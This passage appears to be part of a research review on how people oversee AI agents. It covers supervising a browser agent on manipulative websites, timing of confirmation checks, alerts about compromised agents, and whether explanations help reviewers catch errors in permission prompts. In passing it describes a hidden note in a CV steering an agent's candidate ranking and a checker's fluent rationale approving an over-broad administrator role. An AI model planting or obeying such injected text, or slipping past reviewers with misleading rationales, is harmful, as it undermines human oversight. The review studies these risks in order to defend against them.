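The overreaches in Yan's study were plain from the prompt, but on a manipulative web page the person has to notice something the page hides. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others. They watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause. Letting a recording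 continue signalled approval, and skipping the rest signalled disagreement.

People supervising Operator avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the 16 pages. They did equally well on four, where everybody avoided it, and worse on two. In the first phase of the study, when Operator worked without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation on 11 pages and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Averaging the avoidance rates within each of these two groups of pages makes supervision look less effective.

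| Pages | Average avoidance, person alone | Average avoidance, person supervising |
|---|---|---|
| 11 pages where the agent avoided the manipulation by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 pages where the agent stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

On the 11 pages, a supervisor could do well just by letting the agent work. The other five required human judgement, and supervisors fell for nearly half of the manipulations on them. Among these five, avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for the pre-ticked box and from 45% to 82% for a confusingly worded question, but fell from 40% to 25% for a page that made an optional registration look compulsory. With about 11 people per page and condition, one or two people could account for that drop.

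Part of the improvement came from caution. People often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and this protected them even if they hadn't noticed the manipulation. Every page contained a manipulation, so Tang and colleagues couldn't measure how often these people would have stopped a harmless task. They may have become more willing to stop the agent without getting better at telling manipulative pages from harmless ones.

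Supervisors noticed manipulation slightly less often, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed how the page presented the others. One said that the agent had clicked an item and "I did not even see other ones". Supervisors also had a text panel showing the agent's plan beside the live view of its actions, and some read only the plan. Any written explanation of an action carries this risk, because it directs attention to what the agent considered and away from what it left out.

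A larger study, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. In it, 48 people oversaw agents on live websites under four strategies. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to more reliably than whether they could correct them.

### When to ask for confirmation

The timing of a check can matter as much as its content. Many agents run a whole task and show the user only the result, so one early mistake can spoil every later step. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for deciding when to ask the user to check. It weighs the time a check takes against the expected time to find a mistake later, correct it and redo the steps that followed. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, a run of $n$ steps is free of mistakes with probability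 $p^n$. The study's shopping task has eight steps with an 87.5% chance of success each, so the chance of a run without mistakes is 34%.

The model places checks close together where mistakes are likely. In the paper's five-step example, it places a check after each of the unreliable early steps and none between the last two.

Forty-eight people tried both approaches on simulated shopping, image-editing and video-game tasks. With the model's checks, a task took 229 seconds on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds it took when people checked only at the end. Each check took 38% less time because people had only a few recent steps to consider. The intermediate checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came mid-task, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

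These were ordinary mistakes, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item, and the agent could redo the work. The model minimises time on the assumption that every mistake can be undone, which isn't true of a leaked file or a deleted database. A reviewer has to check actions like those before they happen, even if checking takes more time than it saves. The study measured speed and preference, so it doesn't show that people would catch more dangerous actions by checking at well-chosen moments. It does suggest that a reviewer can examine three recent steps more easily than thirty, which matters in cases like the invoice email, where the harm builds up over several steps.

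### Warnings that interrupt

A designer can add a warning instead of changing when the agent asks. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV influenced the agent's ranking of candidates. Participants got a disclaimer at the start, a small reminder with every response, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious.

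Afterwards, 8.6% of the disclaimer group said they had noticed, or might have noticed, something unusual, compared with 20.0% of the reminder group and 25.0% of the alert group. Fewer could say what had happened (2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert). The paper gives two incompatible sets of group sizes, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The experiment measured whether people noticed a problem, and people who notice one may still approve the result.

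The alert worked much better when checking was quick. In a task about web search results, 50% of people noticed a problem when shown the alert, compared with 9.8% when shown the disclaimer. In a travel-booking task, where people had to compare itineraries in detail, the figures were 15% and 7.9%. This matches the maze experiments, in which an explanation helped only if it made checking easier.

Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts. One participant said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety", taking it as a sign that the system was protecting them. A checker's rationale could raise trust in the same way, whether or not its conclusion is right, because a careful paragraph shows that something has examined the action.

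Other studies also find that people's confidence is a poor guide to their performance. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people overseeing a coding agent ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps and were more confident when a display made the list easier to navigate. In *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), a two-week trial with 45 chatbot users, flags with highlighted evidence made nearly everyone feel more aware of AI's risks but did not clearly change what they did.

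### The missing test of explanations

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied a checker's rationale, its matched rule or a risk label in an agent's permission prompt and then counted the dangerous and harmless actions that people approved. Products already show such explanations to millions of people, and this experiment would be the most direct test of whether the explanations help reviewers.

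The study by Hossain and colleagues comes closest, since its screens ranged from a short description of the action to the full evidence with a statement of the combined consequence, but none showed a verdict. The statement described what would happen, and volunteers had to judge whether the user had forbidden it.

The fuller screens took more time and mental effort, which matters for everyday use. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the fullest screen, and the score for mental workload rose from 27 to 43 out of 100. But correct answers to questions about what the agent was doing also rose, from 57% to 82%. Stating the consequence saved about five seconds compared with leaving people to work it out from the log. When violations ran through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 whether or not the screen stated the consequence.

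The fullest screen stopped 31 more of every 100 unsafe requests, but reviewers took 17 seconds longer per prompt. By a rough calculation, if 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the extra time is worthwhile only if the damage from a dangerous action would take more than about 15 hours to repair. If a checker has already flagged the action and one in six flagged actions is dangerous, that threshold falls to about five and a half minutes. The calculation assumes that people would do as well when danger is rare, which is optimistic. Still, it suggests giving reviewers the full evidence only for flagged actions.

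The nearest evidence on rationales comes from an experiment in which people saw a language model's judgement of a permission request and its reasoning. According to Help Net Security's *AI vs. you*, people often moved towards the model's judgement after reading the reasoning, and some ended up supporting an unsafe decision. We can't tell whether the reasoning did more good than harm without knowing how often people also adopted the model's correct judgements. Participants also faced no consequences for their choices.

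A direct test would keep the actions and verdicts fixed and vary only the information about them in the prompt. Some reviewers would see only the verdict, while others would also see the rationale, the matched rule or the permissions the action would grant. The test would have to include harmless actions and cases where the checker wrongly allowed or wrongly blocked an action, such as the billing case with a fluent rationale for allowing the full administrator role. Researchers could then tell whether the added information improved reviewers' judgment or only made them agree with the checker more often.

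A realistic version of such a test would show each person only one dangerous command, so it would need many participants. An experimenter would need about 530 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 20%. Anthropic's 1,053 testers would have been about enough.

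## Experiments on whether explanations help people notice AI errors

Researchers have run similar tests on product reviews, exam questions, news claims and code. In these tests, participants see an AI's answer, some also see an explanation, and the researchers know which answers are wrong.

Many researchers expected explanations to help people rely on an AI when its reasons made sense and overrule it when they didn't. Early results looked encouraging, but when the AI is much more accurate than the person, a rise in the person's accuracy may mean only that they agreed with it more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people working alone were right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With help from an AI that gave explanations, they were right 75% of the time. The AI alone was right 87% of the time,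 so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For LSAT questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument that a researcher had prepared from a textbook.

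Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 89% without them and 88% with them. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, seeing an explanation of the AI's answer made people more likely to agree with it. They did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these two effects roughly cancelled out.

Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews by themselves. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so a few obvious AI mistakes may have taught them to be wary.

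Later research hasn't shown a general benefit either. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, a blog post about a meta-analysis of more than 300 experimental results, reports that explanations made no significant difference on average to how well people and AI performed together. Some explanations could still have helped while others did harm, so the details of each experiment matter.

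### Arguments for and against the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studies how explanations affect people who can't work out the answer themselves, as they could with a beer review by reading it. The participants had finished high school and were given maths, physics and chemistry problems from a notoriously hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

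The experiment had five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the AI's answer. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the text that R1 generated while working on the problem, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation, in which a different model argued that the answer was right. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, which gave the case for and against the answer.

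| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| One-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

(The sensitivities follow from the two percentages.)

Two-sided explanations look promising. People who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers and accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

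However, the differences are small for a study of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between two-sided explanations and none is about seven answers. The study had 25 people per group and would have needed more than 180 to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, even if four judgements from one person were as informative as one judgement from each of four people. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests with these figures.

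Palod and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion about reasoning traces than their figures support. Their abstract describes traces as persuasive but not informative, and two-sided explanations as the only kind that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw a trace accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, and many more right ones. Their sensitivity (how well they told right answers from wrong ones) was at least as high as with two-sided explanations. False trust, which the study measured as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% with explanations. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. That is plausible, but it would mean that even one-sided explanations gave people useful information.

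Participants judged answers more accurately when they found the reasoning trace unhelpful. They called it unhelpful in 43.5% of cases, and in those cases they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. When they called the trace helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly. A rambling trace may be a sign that the model was struggling, even if the trace isn't a faithful record of how it reached the answer. A tidy justification written afterwards removes that sign. Participants rated the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind.

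Bansal and colleagues had tried two-sided explanations years earlier, highlighting words that counted against the AI's answer as well as words that supported it. People were no more accurate than with one-sided highlights. The researchers also tried showing the other side only when the AI was less confident than usual. On the review tasks, this applied to 25 of the 50 reviews, including seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People became less inclined to agree with the AI on those reviews, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. One likely reason is that the AI was right about the other 18, so the extra doubt could also lead people to reject correct answers.

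### Exam questions and visual puzzles

The best recent result for explanations also comes from LSAT questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave ten questions to 80 science and engineering students in four groups of 20. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. In the table, "recovery" means that a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one.

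| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped students both accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones, so they can't have worked just by making students more likely to agree with it. Only students who saw the explanations beat the AI's own score of 60%, but they still corrected fewer than half of its mistakes.

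The groups were small, and the 20-point rise in recovery amounts to 16 answers. Cohen and colleagues also report exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying error. The gain in accuracy is probably too large to be chance, but the gain in recovery is less certain.

Surprisingly, the AI's explanations did better than the expert's. The expert's explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study and were at most two sentences long. For each wrong option, a researcher had written a supporting argument that matched the tone and length of the textbook's arguments for the right ones. ChatGPT-5 generated arguments for its own wrong answers, and the flaws in those arguments may have been easier to find. Cohen and colleagues didn't test this. If it explains the difference, the benefit of AI explanations could shrink as models generate better arguments.

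In their other task, a hundred students solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. The AI was again right on six items out of ten. Among the kinds of AI help, recovery was lowest when students saw the AI's explanations (16.2%) and highest when they saw its probabilities (37.5%), but these differences narrowly missed statistical significance. Students with any kind of AI help scored 53.5–60.5%, compared with 24.6% for those without, and adding explanations made no reliable difference to scores.

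In a smaller experiment with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered three times: before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%, but their confidence barely changed, going from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81, while their accuracy stayed about the same, at 49%.

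Cohen and colleagues offer several reasons for the contrast between the tasks. A written argument about a written passage is easy to compare with the passage, but readers have to translate a written account of a visual pattern back into shapes. The quality of the explanations probably differed too. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explained the puzzles, and it had such trouble counting the shapes in some of them that the researchers gave it the counts. The probabilities also meant different things, since the AI often spread them over several options on the puzzles but was often almost certain of a wrong answer on the LSAT questions. Because all of these things differed between the tasks, the experiments can't show which one mattered.

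### Explanations and the evidence beside them

An explanation can also affect how much of the underlying evidence people read. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each considered eight claims that an AI had judged true or false. The AI was wrong about half of them. Participants could click to open the two documents the AI had used, and then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

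| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The small differences in how people used the verdicts could easily be due to chance, and sensitivity was about 1.0 in all three groups. So the explanations neither helped people notice errors nor misled them. Fewer of the people given explanations read all the evidence, but they judged about as well, so they apparently got much of what they needed from the quotations and summaries in the explanations.

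That saving is real, but it depended on decent explanations. Warren and colleagues checked each explanation and edited some to make sure they covered what they were supposed to. When the AI was wrong, the explanation still supported its verdict, but it usually pointed to particular evidence, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch. One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". If a checker left the worst fact out of its rationale, the reader would not have that chance and might not open the evidence to find it.

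In trial sessions, participants read the documents, decided whether the claim was true and paid little attention to the AI's verdict. To get people to consider the verdict, Warren and colleagues changed the question from "is this claim true?" to whether to use the AI's prediction, and added a five-minute limit. A verdict may not add much when the evidence is short and directly available.

Eye tracking shows a similar shift of attention. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers, were asked to accept or decline an AI system's suggested changes to a shift plan. Some suggestions came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". With reasons, staff spent 24% of their viewing time on the suggestions, up from 19%, and 65% on the shift plan, down from 73%. They accepted an average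 of 4.50 of six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without.

The software took each reason directly from the scoring rule that had produced the suggestion, so these explanations were faithful, which a language model's rationale may not be. They still made no difference to how many suggestions people accepted. Rollwagen and colleagues didn't measure which suggestions should have been accepted, so the staff may have made better or worse choices while accepting the same number. Spending less time on the plan is a drawback if the plan contains the mistake. With a permission prompt, a reviewer might similarly read the rationale and barely look at the command.

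### Explanations of code

Programmers reviewing an AI's work are closer to the people who approve an agent's actions. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions that an AI had written. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a given condition is false. These assertions checked a function's result. Half were wrong, meaning they would sometimes reject a correct result. Most of the assertions came with a comment explaining in plain English what they checked.

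The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and were equally confident about both. One function returned the numbers that two lists had in common, without repeats. A wrong assertion for it looked reasonable but failed if the first list contained the same number twice. Of the programmers who saw it, 10% noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

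Comments didn't significantly help, even when they described the assertion exactly. Programmers did worst with incomplete comments, which left out one of the conditions the assertion checked. They were right 54% of the time with these, significantly less often than with exact comments and somewhat less often than with no comment (63%). They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5).

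An incomplete explanation is particularly dangerous in a permission prompt because every statement in it can be true. In the billing case, a checker that wrongly allowed the administrator role could write "this role lets the agent view invoices and spending". A reviewer could confirm that this is accurate and still give the agent control of the whole account.

Kaufman and Murali also asked ten programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where a programmer judged an assertion to be wrong, they had worked through a specific input that would break it, often to confirm a suspicion. Such an input takes effort to find but is quick to check. A tool that searched for these inputs might therefore help more than a description of the code, though the experiment didn't include such a tool.

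A study of whole code changes shows how easily agreement with an AI can be mistaken for better judgement. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people accepted or rejected nine real changes with an AI's recommendation.

| Shown with the recommendation | Agreement with the AI | Trust in the AI (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
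| Nothing | 66.7% | 3.41 |
| List of reasons | 89.2% | 3.77 |
| Reasons, plus explanations attached to specific lines | 77.5% | 3.99 |

Every recommendation matched what the project had decided, so more agreement meant more correct decisions by that standard. The study can't show whether the reasons would have persuaded people to accept bad recommendations, and Gao and colleagues propose testing this next. A programming mistake also paired some code changes with some kinds of explanation more often than others, which may account for part of the differences.

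People trusted the version with explanations attached to specific lines most, but they agreed with it less often than with the plain list (a difference that wasn't significant after correction). All the comments that questioned the AI's reasoning came from people using this version. One of them found the argument plausible but noticed that the AI's final decision contradicted it, the same kind of mismatch that researchers look for in checkers' rationales. More specific reasons seem to give people more to disagree with. That didn't help in this study, where the AI was right, but it could help when the AI is wrong.

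Plain warnings also failed to overcome people's reliance on AI advice in an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, described in *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026). The 76 participants used a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had manipulated to recommend MD5, an insecure hashing method.

### Whether the reader can check the explanation

Explanations may help when people can check them against something in front of them, which would account for these mixed results. Fok and Weld make a similar argument, and the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues support this account.

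| Task and explanation | What the reader could check it against | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large mazes, highlighted route | The walls | Better |
| LSAT, AI's explanation (Cohen and colleagues) | The question's text | Better |
| LSAT, researcher's explanation (Bansal and colleagues) | The question's text | Worse |
| Beer reviews, highlighted words | The review | Worse |
| Engineering exam, four kinds of text | Mostly the reader's own knowledge | No clear difference |
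| Visual puzzles, written explanation | The puzzle | No clear difference |
| Fact-checking, written explanation | Two documents | No clear difference |
| Assertions, written comment | The function's code | No benefit; worst with incomplete comments |

The account is wrong in this simple form, because in most of these experiments explanations didn't help people notice errors even though the material was on the screen or one click away.

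A stricter version does better. The explanation has to make checking quicker, and a wrong answer has to produce a flaw that the reader will see when they check. A highlighted route through a large maze meets both conditions. Highlighted words in a beer review meet neither, because the review takes only about 17 seconds to judge anyway, and the words are in the review whether or not the AI has read it correctly, so a reader who checks them finds nothing wrong. A reader who checks an incomplete comment on a piece of code also finds nothing wrong with it.

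The two LSAT results are harder to reconcile. Both studies used written arguments about a written question, but one kind of argument helped people recover from the AI's mistakes and the other made things worse. The stricter version can explain this only if the arguments for wrong answers had more visible flaws in Cohen and colleagues' study, and nobody has compared them. It also fits the results partly because it was formed with them in mind. Only the maze experiments deliberately varied how easy an explanation was to check. The stricter version is therefore still a guess, though the best available, about which explanations will help reviewers, and it needs a direct test on something like a list of permissions.

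### From quizzes to permission prompts

In one respect, explanations should work better in permission prompts than in an engineering exam. The reviewer often already knows the most important fact, because they wrote the request. Someone who asked for read-only billing access can compare that with a list of what the role permits, and can reject the role without knowing which one would have been correct. A student who rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one. Cohen and colleagues' recovery rates may therefore understate how often people would stop an action they doubted.

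The office-task experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports this. Its fuller screens gave people facts to compare with the user's own restriction, and with them people approved fewer unsafe requests. Their confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. The Brier score, which measures the gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where zero is perfect, fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the fullest screen. By contrast, explanations of the visual puzzles and incomplete comments on code had only made people more confident.

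The biggest obstacle is that dangerous actions are rare. The AI was wrong on half of the items in Palod and colleagues' study and 40% of those in Cohen and colleagues', so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Suppose instead that a reviewer sees 1,000 verdicts from an automated checker, ten of them wrong, and accepts right and wrong verdicts at the same rates as participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment.

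| Explanation | Wrong verdicts caught (of 10) | Right verdicts rejected (of 990) | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 392 | 60% |
| One-sided | 4.2 | 257 | 74% |
| Two-sided | 5.3 | 320 | 68% |
| Any, with every verdict accepted | 0 | 0 | 99% |

Overall accuracy is misleading here too. One-sided explanations score better on it than the other kinds, even though reviewers caught the fewest mistakes with them, and accepting every verdict would score higher still. Reviewers who found nearly every verdict right would soon reject far fewer, so the exact figures aren't a forecast. None of these experiments shows whether an explanation would still help at that point.

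Users also face far more prompts than quiz participants face questions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who get hundreds in a session, and in 80 of its 290 reports the user had let actions run without asking. The explanations in the experiments would be much too long for these users. Gao and colleagues' lists of reasons averaged 320 words, and the explanations attached to lines of code added another 473. Kaufman and Murali's programmers took about 94 seconds per assertion without a comment and 115 with an exact one. By comparison, participants in Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant spent 8 to 12 seconds on a prompt.

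If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, two-sided explanations for every action would raise 999 needless objections for each useful one, and reviewers would soon learn to skip them. It makes more sense to show both sides only when the checker has flagged an action or is unsure about it, much as Bansal and colleagues did with the AI's less confident answers. A checker such as Arbiter, which already writes the best case for each side before its verdict, could supply the text. Nobody has tested whether reviewers would make better decisions with these explanations.

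Another difference is that quiz participants see every answer the AI gives, while users of Codex and Claude Code mostly see explanations of blocked actions, where the checker's possible mistake is being too strict. If one-sided rationales make people more inclined to agree with those verdicts, the immediate result would be that users give up more often on harmless actions they could have approved.
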